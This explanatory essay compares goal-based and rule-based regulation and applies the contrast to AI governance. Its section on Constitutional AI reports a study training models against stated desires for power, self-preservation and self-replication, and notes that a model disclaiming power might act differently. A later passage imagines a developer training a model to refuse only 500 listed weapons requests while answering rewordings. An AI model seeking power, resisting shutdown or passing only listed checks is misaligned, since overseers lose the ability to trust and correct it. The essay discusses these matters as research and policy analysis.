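# Goal-based and rule-based principles for governing AI

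## What is the difference between governing by goals and governing by rules?

Regulation uses binding commands to bring about a result that people and firms would not reach on their own. That result is the regulatory objective, such as fewer road deaths or AI systems that do not help anyone build a weapon. Once an authority has chosen an objective, it must decide how to write the command. A rule-based approach states precisely and in advance what the regulated party must or must not do. A goal-based approach states the result and leaves the regulated party to judge how to achieve it. Lawyers and economists have debated this choice for decades, mostly with examples from outside computing, of which the speed limit is the most common.

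### One road, two laws

A legislature that wants safe motorways could forbid anyone to exceed 70 mph, or it could require people to drive no faster than is prudent in all the circumstances, a wording close to one that Montana once used. Both versions appear in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a paper that the Oxford researcher Christopher Decker completed for the UK government in 2015.

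With the 70 mph rule, the drafters do the hard thinking. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, explains that they have to consider 75 mph on a dry day, the same speed in bad weather, a higher speed on a dry road and so on before they can settle on a number. The rule is then easy to apply, because the driver can check the speedometer, the police officer can use a radar gun, and the court only has to decide whether the driver exceeded 70 mph. Since the court doesn't consider whether 70 mph was safe on that stretch of road in that fog, a driver who does 70 on ice complies with the law, while one who does 75 on an empty road at dawn breaks it.

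The prudence law takes far less drafting because the legislature has left most of the decisions to other people. The driver must weigh the rain, the traffic and the state of the tyres throughout the journey. The officer has a radar reading as only one piece of evidence and must use judgement for the rest. The court has to reconstruct the conditions and decide what would have been prudent in them, and the driver doesn't find out until then whether he judged correctly.

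Decker boils the contrast down to five points, which the table below restates as questions.

| | Goal-based approach | Rule-based approach |
|---|---|---|
| How precise is the directive? | Open to interpretation ("prudent") | Exact (70 mph) |
| Who decides its content? | The regulated party, by interpreting the goal | Whoever drafts the rule, such as a regulator |
| When does the content become fixed? | When the regulated party interprets the goal and acts | When the drafters write the rule |
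| What ties it to the objective? | The regulated party aims at the objective directly | An assumption that obeying the rule serves the objective |
| What does an enforcer investigate? | Whether the conduct was consistent with the goal | Whether the party obeyed the rule |

The fourth row matters a great deal because both approaches rest on assumptions that are not true everywhere. Once a rule is in force, it operates independently of the policy behind it. The number 70 is a measurable proxy for safety, and if it is a poor proxy, perfect obedience will not produce safe roads. The goal-based approach assumes, less visibly, that people with room to choose will think harder about how to serve the objective.

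Decker and Kaplow disagree about the third row. Decker says the regulated party settles what a goal means by acting on it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis focused on timing, Kaplow (1992) says an open-ended duty gets its content only after people have acted. Each is right about a different decision, since the driver decides first and provisionally, and the court decides last. A firm under a goal-based law therefore has only limited freedom, because when it judges what the goal requires, it is also predicting how someone else will judge.

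Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, since the two are easily confused. Korobkin gives the example of a divorce law that grants the mother custody unless she is addicted to drugs. The exception makes the law more complicated, but it is still a rule because a competent lawyer could work out beforehand who would get custody.

### Five names for the alternative

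Most writers agree on what a rule-based approach is, but the alternative has at least five names: principles-based, standards-based, outcome-based, performance-based and goal-based regulation. Decker finds that writers often use "outcome-based" and "performance-based" interchangeably, for regimes in which the regulator sets a result and holds firms to it. Writers agree less about "principles" and "standards". Some treat them as the same thing, while others use "principles" for moral or ethical values and "standards" for policy objectives against which a regulator can measure conduct.

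Writers who distinguish goals from principles often cite the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. For Dworkin, a goal is an improvement in some economic, political or social feature of the community, while a principle concerns justice, fairness or some other part of morality. He connected goals with the interests of the community as a whole and principles with the rights of individuals. For example, reducing road deaths is a goal, and it is a principle that nobody should be fined under a law whose meaning they could not have known. A law requiring drivers to be prudent might well serve that goal but violate that principle.

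Regulators have used these terms more loosely. The Financial Services Authority, the UK's former financial regulator, called its approach principles-based, but critics pointed out that the label covered several approaches, some better described as outcome-based. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales distinguishes the two terms. Its principles underpin every requirement, and its outcomes describe what a solicitor must achieve in a particular context to satisfy those principles. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on AI in finance, lists principles-based and result-based regulation as separate philosophies. Its example of the first is Australia's 2019 framework, which gives general guidance, and its example of the second is Singapore's 2019 framework, which regulates by outcome.

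Decker doubts that anyone can settle in the abstract whether these differences are real, because that depends on how the people who obey, enforce and interpret a provision understand it. He uses "goals-based" for the whole family, partly because "principles" leaves it unclear whether ethics is included and "standards" can refer to almost anything. "Standard" is even more confusing in AI, where it has two nearly opposite meanings. A technical standard is a detailed specification written by a standards body, while a standard in legal theory is an open-ended duty, such as acting as a reasonable person would.

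In ordinary policy writing, a "principle" is a general statement meant to guide many decisions, and it may express a goal, a value or a limit on conduct. A list of principles for AI is therefore not necessarily goal-based. For example, it could include "No AI system may launch a weapon without human approval", which works much like a rule.

### Means or ends, one cause or the whole problem

Management-based regulation requires a firm to make and follow its own plan for controlling a risk, without prescribing specific precautions or measuring the result. An inspector checks whether the plan is adequate and whether the firm follows it. For example, a haulage company might have to write down how it will stop its drivers from speeding, and then do so. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named the approach in *Management-Based Regulation*, drawing on their study of food safety, industrial safety and environmental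 protection.

This is neither a speed limit nor a duty of prudence. Cases like it persuaded the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who helped name it, that the usual labels were part of the problem. In *Rule Design*, Coglianese (2024) replaces them with two questions. The first is whether a provision requires a firm to take some action (means) or to achieve or avoid some result (ends). The second is whether the provision addresses one contributing cause ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro").

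*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (US National Academy of Sciences, 2018) points out that car regulation in the United States includes both kinds. There are hundreds of federal vehicle safety standards, each covering a single factor in crashes or injuries, such as lighting, stability or braking. But the same agency regulates fuel economy by setting an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and letting the company trade off weight, engine size and the mix of models as it likes.

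| | Commands means | Commands ends |
|---|---|---|
| One contributing cause (micro) | Install a particular type of valve. Usual name: prescriptive regulation | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit. Usual name: performance-based regulation |
| The whole problem (macro) | Set up and run a safety management programme. Usual name: management-based regulation | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. Usual name: general duty clause |

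The grid clears up some of the confusion over names, but it also shows how inconsistently they are used. The Academy's own list of common labels groups "goal-based regulation" with management-based regulation, as a command about means, while Decker uses "goal-based" for commands about ends. "Performance-based" appears in two of the four cells. Management-based regulation is also prescriptive in one respect, because the firm must do the planning even though it may choose its own valves.

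The grid leaves out precision, which Coglianese treats as a separate choice. A sulphur dioxide limit is as exact as a speed limit, yet the factory decides how to meet it. The sulphur dioxide limit is goal-based if the test is freedom over means, which Decker calls the defining feature, but it looks like a rule if the test is exactness. The prudence law has the reverse combination. It is vaguer than the 70 mph limit but no broader, since both concern only speed. A duty to "drive safely at all times", another of Decker's examples, comes much closer to addressing the whole problem.

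### A scale with mixtures in the middle

Pure versions of either approach are rare. Decker describes a scale from exact rules with no exceptions to broad goals with no guidance, and places real regimes somewhere in between.

Laws also move along the scale after they are written, as judges apply them. In one of Korobkin's examples, a speed limit remains a rule if judges only occasionally excuse drivers who sped up to avoid hitting another car or to get a sick friend to hospital. If judges start excusing drivers often and unpredictably, the limit gradually becomes an open-ended standard, even if the posted number stays the same. Precedent has the opposite effect. Suppose a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court holds that an apartment without heating is not habitable. Once later courts treat that decision as settling the matter for every unheated apartment, the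 standard contains a rule that apartments must have heating.

Goals tend to become more like rules as regulators and firms apply them. Officials who enforce a broad goal tend to fill in its details with guidelines and past decisions, even though this limits their own discretion. When most firms in an industry interpret a goal the same way, their shared interpretation works much like a rule.

The distinction is still worth making, although some legal scholars conclude from all this that it isn't. Korobkin's test still sorts most laws by whether anyone can list, before the event, the facts that will decide the case. This is possible for the 70 mph limit but not for the prudence law.

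Other mixtures are deliberate, and they differ in which part is binding. In Decker's typology, a goal-based hybrid combines binding goals with non-binding help, such as guidance, accounts of best practice, or a safe harbour, which is a specified way of acting that the regulator accepts as compliance with a broader duty. A rule-based hybrid has binding rules accompanied by a statement of their purpose, or softened by exceptions and qualifications. A goal-based hybrid law for motorways would require drivers to be prudent and add that 70 mph is normally prudent in dry weather. A rule-based hybrid would forbid driving above 70 mph, state that the purpose is to save lives, and exempt ambulances. Although the two laws could read much alike, a driver caught at 75 on an empty, dry road could argue that the speed was lawful only under the goal-based one.

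Non-binding guidance can still put pressure on firms to comply. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, issues Approved Codes of Practice under its broad duties. A firm that departs from a code has to justify how its own methods meet the objective, so a cautious firm may well find it simpler to follow the code. The Financial Services Authority once let firms choose between a safe harbour of detailed rules and their own practices, provided they could satisfy the regulator that these would achieve the same result. The legal scholar Cristie Ford noted that a firm could game this choice by looking for loopholes in the rules and appealing to the principles only if the regulator objected.

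### The same choice in AI

Much of the argument over AI regulation concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a developer broadly, as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. Laws about frontier AI usually target only the companies that train the most powerful models, so they must define where the frontier is, which raises the same problem as setting a speed limit.

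The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises by sixteen companies, define frontier AI by comparison with "the most advanced models", a phrase that, like "prudent", requires judgement to apply. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) instead defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computational operations. An amount of computation above which a model falls under extra duties is called a compute threshold, and a company can often tell before training begins whether it will cross one. The threshold is a proxy for what models can do, which is the legislature's concern, so the act requires a state department to assess every year, starting no later than 2027, whether the definition still identifies the models at the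 frontier.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) instead define the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold. They include the agents and robots that people build on top of the models because, they argue, tools and permissions also move the boundary.

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Most frameworks are if-then commitments, under which the company will apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them.

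California requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a framework. The act lists the subjects the framework must cover and leaves the thresholds to the company. This is management-based regulation, and it fits neither column of Decker's table. In his scheme, either a regulator fixes the content in advance or the regulated party fixes it while acting. Under the California act, the regulated party fixes the content in advance.

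## What do AI principles look like when they start from a stated goal?

*A Roadmap for Governing AI*, by the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), proposes that technology ought to advance human flourishing. From that goal, it derives a set of government tasks and the offices that would carry them out. The 2025 journal version keeps the same goal. By contrast, a safety framework of the kind California requires does not have to cover what a company's models are for.

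### From human flourishing to a licensing office

Allen and colleagues base their argument on what people need in order to flourish. They begin with autonomy, because people thrive when they can direct their own lives. Autonomy includes negative liberties, such as protection for a person's body, property and conscience, and positive liberties, such as voting and running for office. Everyone lives under rules that other people helped to make, so nobody is fully autonomous without a share in making them. They conclude that autonomy requires democratic government, and add that it also requires material prosperity and a productive role in the economy. They call this view power-sharing liberalism.

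This means they don't have to measure flourishing directly. They divide it into individual and community well-being, democratic stability, and economic empowerment, and sort the risks and opportunities of AI under those headings. Under democratic stability, for example, they list the risk that people can no longer verify what they read online and the opportunity for more people to engage in politics. They also used the headings as a checklist for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and found that it had begun to address well-being and the economy but had overlooked democratic stability.

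Six governance tasks follow.

| Task | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Block and mitigate harm | Existing agencies apply existing law on rights and discrimination; an AI regulator coordinates them; an industry board certifies low-risk products |
| See and master new capabilities | The regulator licenses laboratories working on new models and sets criteria for deployment; government buys its own computing power for tests |
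| Block bad actors | Tools that authenticate content, security testing, international sharing of information |
| Steer toward public goods | Public research funding where commercial firms are a poor vehicle |
| Build human capital | Technical graduates spend part of their careers in national service; agencies hire staff trained in ethics |
| Sustain democratic control | Ranked-choice or approval voting, non-partisan primaries, civic education, digital tools for taking part in government |

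A government with no opinion about flourishing could adopt most of the proposals on harm, capabilities and bad actors, such as licences, audits and the European Union's four levels of risk. The goal of flourishing makes more difference to the other tasks, since a framework built only to prevent harm would be unlikely to include voting reform or publicly funded research.

A government that starts from a goal may well give firms rules, rather than set them a goal and let them choose how to meet it. Allen and colleagues want to move authority over technology from private individuals to public institutions, so under their scheme a laboratory would need a licence and would have to meet the regulator's criteria before releasing a model with new capabilities.

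### The complaint about preventing harm

Allen and colleagues describe the prevailing approach to AI governance as reactive, punitive and devoted to defending the status quo. Their main example is the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. Such frameworks borrow heavily from the ethics of human-subjects research, which has historically focused on harm to individuals. That focus can miss wider effects. For example, coal mining injured miners, but studying them individually would not reveal that coal also powered an economy that made billions of people more secure, or that burning it heated the climate.

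AI can have the same kind of wider effect. A risk framework can easily describe the harm to defendants when a court uses biased software to decide on bail. But if judges gradually hand their decisions to the software, the public may also lose confidence in the courts, even though no single decision caused this loss.

The paper finds three gaps in the EU's AI Act. The act often neglects harm from building AI, such as poor working conditions and carbon emissions, it fails to ban some dangerous uses, and it has no strategy for spotting new harms as systems grow more powerful. The paper concedes that the EU could close the first two gaps by extending its existing framework. It also assessed an early draft, and the final act added duties for general-purpose models, which partly addresses the third gap.

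Their stronger point is that a regulator whose only job is to prevent harm has no reason to notice when no company finds it profitable to build a useful medicine or teaching tool. But a firm can always do more for human flourishing, even after it has controlled a specified harm well enough. So Allen and colleagues may be right about what governments should aim for without having given firms a duty they could know they had met.

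### Principles that start elsewhere

The Asilomar AI Principles also open with a goal. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gathered AI researchers and others at Asilomar in California, where they produced 23 principles. The first is that research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The others include values such as privacy and shared prosperity, advice on cooperation between research teams, and limits such as avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Unlike Allen and colleagues, the drafters did not try to derive their other principles from the opening goal. They also did not assign anyone to decide what counts as beneficial.

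Most sets of AI principles have no governing aim. In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a comparison of 36 prominent documents and found eight recurring themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness, human control, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Fairness appeared in every document, and privacy and accountability in 97% of them. The promotion of human values, which comes closest to a governing aim, appeared in 69%. The OECD's principles and the five that the UK gave its regulators are also lists without a governing aim.

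In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI division, argue that governance should be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. "Agile" means that rules must change as quickly as the technology does. "Impermeable" means that no country or company can escape the regime, since a single defector could release a dangerous model. "Targeted" means matching each policy tool to a particular risk. These are qualities of a well-built regime, and governments with quite different aims could want all five, although "precautionary" does imply that avoiding catastrophe comes first.

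Bremmer and Suleyman use "inclusive" more narrowly than readers might expect. They want to include technology companies, even as parties to international agreements, because they think nobody can oversee AI properly without the firms that control it. Allen and colleagues also favour inclusive governance, but they want to reduce those firms' concentrated control, and this is the main disagreement between the two proposals.

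### One diagnostic system, several answers

Suppose a hospital is considering a system that reads scans for lung cancer. The hospital's radiologists catch 80 of every 100 cancers. The system catches 90, with no more false alarms, but it gives only a probability, and neither the hospital nor the manufacturer can explain why a patient received a particular one.

If the hospital's goal is only to reduce deaths from cancer, it should use the system. The decision is harder if the goal is flourishing. Better health is a strong reason to use the system, but Allen and colleagues also value autonomy and warn against products that take away "our ability to understand what's happening to us". They prefer technology that expands human abilities to technology that replaces people. A hospital that accepted these values would probably adopt the system on conditions. A doctor would stay in charge of the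 diagnosis, patients would learn how the hospital had read their scans and could ask to have only a radiologist read them, and the public would have some say in how the hospital used the system.

If the hospital used the Berkman Klein themes, safety would favour the system, explainability would count against it, and human control would call for a doctor who can overrule it. Fairness would lead the hospital to check whether the system works equally well for all patients, because it would still catch 90 cancers in 100 overall if it caught 92 in 100 for nine-tenths of patients and only 72 in 100 for the remaining tenth. The list helps the hospital notice this, but it does not rank the themes, so it cannot settle whether ten more detected cancers are worth the missing explanations. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a commentary on attempts to gather public views about AI, also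 criticises lists of principles in general because it is often unclear whether someone has upheld a principle, or what to do when two of them conflict.

A rule can give a quicker answer. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions such as explicit consent. The hospital may therefore use the system if a doctor makes the diagnosis, but it needs an exception if the system decides alone. This answer doesn't depend on how many cancers the system catches or whether it explains its diagnoses.

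The answers differ because the deciding fact depends on the approach. Under the goal, it is what happens to patients and to their control over their lives. Under the rule, it is whether a human made the decision, which is open to dispute if a doctor approves every result in ten seconds. Under the value list, every fact is relevant but none is decisive. Bremmer and Suleyman's principles don't help the hospital, but they would give a health regulator reason to revisit its decision as the systems improved.

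### Who decides what flourishing means?

Two people could both want patients to flourish and still disagree about the scan reader. One might argue that a patient who dies of a missed cancer loses every other part of flourishing, so the hospital should use the more accurate system everywhere and address explanations later. The other might argue that medicine nobody can question turns patients into objects, regardless of how many lives it saves. Both arguments fit the word "flourishing", so a manager with the power to interpret it could choose either policy and say the goal requires it.

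This main objection to starting from a broad goal applies to more than flourishing. In *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, Coeckelbergh (2025) observes that people broadly agree that AI should serve the common good, but that it is unclear what they mean. Coeckelbergh also criticises a tendency to deny that the question is political and leave it to technical experts.

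Allen and colleagues want public institutions to decide what flourishing requires, and they think this can succeed only if a self-governing public steers those institutions. On their account, sharing power is part of flourishing, so an official who imposed even a wise interpretation from above would fail to serve the goal. They also list values that any arrangement should respect, including "difference without domination", so a majority could not do whatever it liked to a minority in the name of flourishing.

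The reply is a good answer to the objection that the interpreter can choose any answer. An agency that has to defend its choice in public, and that voters can eventually overrule, has less freedom than a company interpreting its own mission statement. People who lose the argument about the scan reader can also reopen it when the evidence changes.

This approach works less well outside democracies. Anyone who values welfare more than self-government can reject the step from flourishing to autonomy, and the authors acknowledge that their case for democratic values is problematic for non-democratic societies. Even in the United States, they recommend changes to elections and civic education because they think the public needs more power to steer its institutions. Until those changes are made, officials would do much of the interpreting.

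Democratic input can also produce principles as vague as the goal they were meant to clarify. OpenAI funded teams to gather such input on how AI should behave, and according to *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, most of the teams aimed for general statements of principle. Carl Miller, who worked on one of the projects, said that values and principles were a good starting point for discussion but unsatisfying material for making policy.

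So the reply succeeds only if the procedure decides particular cases. Suppose a panel of patients and doctors decided that hospitals may use an AI scan reader whose results are unexplained, provided it is clearly more accurate and a doctor reviews each result. The next hospital would know whether it could use one. The broad goal would then contain a rule, much as the duty to provide habitable apartments came to contain a rule about heating.

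### Principles for the models themselves

Some principles govern the conduct of AI models rather than companies. A developer could train a model that follows all of them and still neglect its own security or skip safety tests. But researchers can train similar systems, some on a general goal and others on specific instructions, and compare the results, which is an experiment no legislature could run.

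In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used principles that start from a stated goal. They worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Constitutional AI is a training method that replaces much of the feedback from human raters with feedback from a model. One model writes two answers to a question, and another picks the better answer according to a written principle. The researchers use many such choices to train a preference model that scores answers, then use those scores as rewards while training the final assistant.

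For the specific version, the team chose five traits and wrote four principles against each. The traits were stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication; insistence on an identity of its own; and a tendency to seek risk. The general version used nine wordings of one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", with 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. The team also trained another general version on the same questions and answers as the specific one, so that only the principles differed.

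Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of roughly a thousand questions, most offering one harmless and one risky answer. The specific version did slightly better on average. The general versions came close on several traits but did worse on identity, where they preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. If so, the general principle fell short where it was least obvious how the goal applied, which is also where a person following a broad duty would be most likely to go wrong.

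The general principle was effective on these traits only in the largest of the preference models the researchers tested, which ranged from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With that principle, the largest model also recognised ordinary harmful answers better than a preference model trained partly on human judgements of harm, which surprised the researchers.

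An assistant trained on the general principle and on human ratings of helpfulness was about as helpful as one trained with a conventional constitution, and nearly as harmless. Without the helpfulness ratings, the assistant became evasive after about 250 steps of training, so training on one broad goal had made it less helpful than its designers wanted.

The experiment slightly overstates how much the general principle achieved alone. The researchers produced the 97,706 questions by giving a model examples from 44 earlier questions about the five traits, so the training material already focused on power and self-preservation before any principle was applied. The tests also measured what models wrote about power, and a model that disclaims any interest in power might still act differently. A model with 175 billion parameters was large for 2023, but far more capable models now exist, so the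 result is best read as early evidence that applying a broad goal takes considerable ability.

Later papers have taken up questions that Kundu and colleagues left open. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions for models, noted that nobody had investigated how far a trained model follows a specific principle in its constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) addresses a problem that Kundu and colleagues had called potentially huge. A model works out what "good for humanity" means from its training data, so it may favour the perspectives that are most common there, and its developers may struggle to detect this before release. This makes the vagueness objection harder to answer, because voters cannot remove a model's interpretation of humanity's interests at the next election.

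OpenAI has chosen not to give its models a goal of this kind. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants them to behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models obeyed or refused instructions according to a view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding an enormous range of moral questions. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models still need written guidance. An intelligent model can solve a mathematical problem without detailed rules, but intelligence does not determine how to trade one value against another. And if the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, outsiders would have no definite policy to criticise.

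The Spec instead relies on a chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail when instructions conflict. Users and developers cannot override its hard rules, which cover dangerous requests such as help with making a bomb. They can change its defaults, so a user who asks for insulting jokes about himself should generally get them, despite a default against abuse.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to the need for good judgement in situations that instructions do not address. The company calls faithfulness the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance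 on style.

This shift from rules to values is smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The chain of command is fundamentally the same, and the five values are still rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character. Mowshowitz also points out that the values often conflict. The chain of command can settle a conflict between two people's instructions, but it does not rank honesty against care. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, which leaves the difficult cases unexplained.

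The revised Spec gives clearer guidance on who should interpret a person's interests. If a user wants to send an angry email that he may later regret, a model trained only to do what is best for humanity might decide that the email should not be sent. Under the Spec, the model can point out the likely consequences, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as his actual decision. Whether the model behaves this way depends on its training, and OpenAI has admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

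## When should a goal work better than a rule?

If the principle is a goal such as human flourishing, each hospital has to work out what it requires of an AI that reads scans. A regulator could instead work this out once for every hospital. Which is better depends partly on how many hospitals face the question and how soon the answer goes out of date. Kaplow's 1992 economic analysis starts from this trade-off.

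### The price of deciding early

As with the two motorway laws, a rule takes more work to write than an open-ended duty, but the duty takes more work each time somebody applies it. Deciding in advance therefore saves work when the same situation keeps coming up, while most of that advance work is wasted when situations are rare or very different from one another.

Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a goal costs 100 to write and 10 each time. The rule costs 900 more at the start but saves 9 per use, so the two break even at 100 uses. If firms and officials apply the law 40 times a year for five years, or 200 times in all, the rule costs less overall.

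| | Goal | Rule, written once | Rule, rewritten every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 uses | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 2,100 | 1,200 | 5,200 |

The rule costs much less than the goal if it lasts five years, but much more if the technology changes so fast that officials must rewrite it every year. Even one rewrite in five years would make the rule cost more, because writing it twice brings its total to 2,200. With yearly rewrites, the rule would be worth having only if people applied it at least 109 times a year. The choice therefore depends on how often people use a rule before it goes out of date.

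Fast change in AI does not always favour goals over rules. Few companies develop frontier models, so a duty that applies only when one of them releases a major new model might come up a few dozen times a year. A rule about software that sorts job applications would apply to thousands of employers, so within months it could justify the effort of writing it, even if officials expected to replace it the following year.

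Rewriting rules takes time as well as money. In a 1995 article on the problems with rules, quoted by Decker, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency took over a year and a half to prepare a rule, half a year to receive public comments, and sixteen months to analyse them and issue the rule. That comes to about forty months. The EU's AI Act also took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and Fudan University points out that revision of the Act began in March 2026, less than 20 months after it entered into force.

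One proposal in that revision was to postpone the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the delay was proposed because the technical standards that spell out those duties were unlikely to be complete before late 2026. The broad requirements were ready on time, but they would have been harder to apply without the detail in those standards.

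The sums above depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check in advance. If each yearly update cost 200 instead of 1,000, the rule would cost 2,000 over five years, slightly less than the goal. But if early decisions settled enough questions to cut the cost of each use of the goal from 10 to 3 after the first 50 uses, the goal would cost 1,050, less than a rule that never changes.

Kaplow also assumes that officials would give the law the same content whether they decided it before or after the event. They often would not, because they learn from what happened and because people tend to judge a decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly. The sums also leave out the harm that a law fails to prevent. A rule that costs 1,200 to run is the worse choice if it allows a disaster that a goal would have prevented.

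### Three laws for ageing pilots

Whether a law catches the right cases depends on more than how exact it is. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) divides precision into three qualities. A transparent law uses words that everyone concerned understands the same way. An accessible law is easy to apply to a concrete case. A congruent law produces the behaviour lawmakers wanted.

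Diver illustrates these qualities with three laws on when a commercial pilot must stop flying:

- **Nobody may fly after turning 60.** This was the actual American rule. Anyone can apply it, but it grounds many pilots who are fit to fly and may leave some younger ones in the air who are not.
- **Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.** This is close to what the authority wants, but two doctors could examine the same pilot and disagree.
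- **Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements fall within certain combinations, set out in tables.** This is objective and perhaps accurate, but laborious to use.

Combining a goal with a rule doesn't help much. The authority could keep the age limit and exempt older pilots who are "reasonably healthy", but that brings back the vagueness. It could instead exempt those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, a test that is exact but has little to do with flying an airliner.

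The choices for frontier AI are similar. California's compute threshold resembles the age limit, and a ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the unreasonable-risk law for pilots. A regulator could also publish tables showing which combinations of scores on dozens of tests for dangerous abilities would keep a model off the market, but it would have to keep updating them.

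A law is over-inclusive if it covers conduct that does not threaten its objective, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct that does. A compute threshold can be both, covering a very large but harmless model and missing a smaller one that is good at designing viruses. Critics usually find these faults in rules, but Diver points out that a vague law can have them too in practice, because people misinterpret it. Making a law more exact replaces the interpreter's mistakes with the drafter's. A drafter's mistake at least affects everyone in the same position equally, but it lasts until someone amends the law.

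Diver expects exact wording to be most useful where violations are easy to hide, as with unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, or where many scattered officials have to apply the law. Flexible wording is better where the same act does very different amounts of harm. For example, the same amount of a pollutant may do far more damage in one stream than in another.

He also notes that large or divided bodies tend to prefer open-ended wording because it requires less agreement. So a legislature may pass a broad goal for AI because it trusts firms' judgement, or because it could not agree on anything narrower.

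### How firms respond

Firms can also engage in creative compliance, which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse 500 listed requests for help with weapons. A developer could train the model to refuse those 500 but still answer the same questions when they are worded differently. The regulator might then add another 500, and the developer could do the same again. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whom Decker cites, compares the resulting mass of rules to signposts that show a clever lawyer what to steer around. Firms that can afford such lawyers gain the most from creative compliance.

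Rules do not eliminate official discretion. Sunstein observes that no drafter knows every situation a law will apply to, and that ordinary language leaves gaps. Officials therefore still use judgement when they decide which rule fits a case or whether to enforce it. Sunstein's examples include statutes that the Environmental Protection Agency chose not to enforce. This discretion can be harder to challenge than a regulator's open judgement about a goal, because the official appears to be only applying a rule.

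A goal would close the loophole in the list of 500 requests, since the developer would still be responsible for a dangerous model. But firms would be less certain what they had to do, and would respond differently. Suppose a further safety test costs $500,000, and a firm sees a one-in-four chance that the regulator will later decide the goal required the test and fine the firm $1 million for skipping it. The expected fine is $250,000, so a bold firm skips the test. A cautious firm that could not survive the fine pays for the test, and may abandon a useful product for fear of having to pay for another test.

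The same goal has led the bold firm to do too little to comply and the cautious firm to do more than it needs to. Raising the fine to $3 million would make the test worthwhile for the bold firm, but it would frighten the cautious one further and punish firms severely for misreading a vague law.

The evidence on firms' behaviour is mixed. Decker cites accounting research that found less aggressive reporting under imprecise standards. Decker also cites a 2012 study of American lenders, some of which had concluded that evading a broad duty was a reasonable business decision.

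Broad goals also give regulators a lot of power. An official can favour some firms over others, or condemn a sensible decision because it turned out badly. The opposite danger is that regulators come to rely on the industry and its consultants to tell them what the goal means.

Decker reports several paradoxes of principles-based regulation that the legal scholar Julia Black described in 2008. Firms are free to choose their methods, yet they often end up using the same ones, because the regulator accepts only certain practices or because firms treat its guidance as binding. Principles-based regulation encourages firms to take ethical responsibility, but it also turns compliance into a judgement about risk, in which breaking the law is one of the options. It can help regulators and firms to trust each other, though it hardly works without some trust between them already.

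Black also found that explanations can make a vague duty harder to follow. The UK's Financial Services Authority explained its principles in so many speeches and policy documents that firms checked each new speech for a change of approach. Tough enforcement adds to the problem because firms that fear punishment ask for detailed rules.

The trust paradox may be the hardest to solve in AI. A new regulator has no history with the companies it supervises, and it can't wait to build one before deciding whether to believe what they tell it about their models.

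### Five tests that disagree about AI

Decker found that most writers say the choice between goals and rules depends on the setting, and that few prefer either in general. Their reasons are mainly theoretical, because little research has systematically compared the two approaches in practice. The table condenses the factors he collected into five tests and applies them to AI.

| Test | A goal suits | A rule suits | AI |
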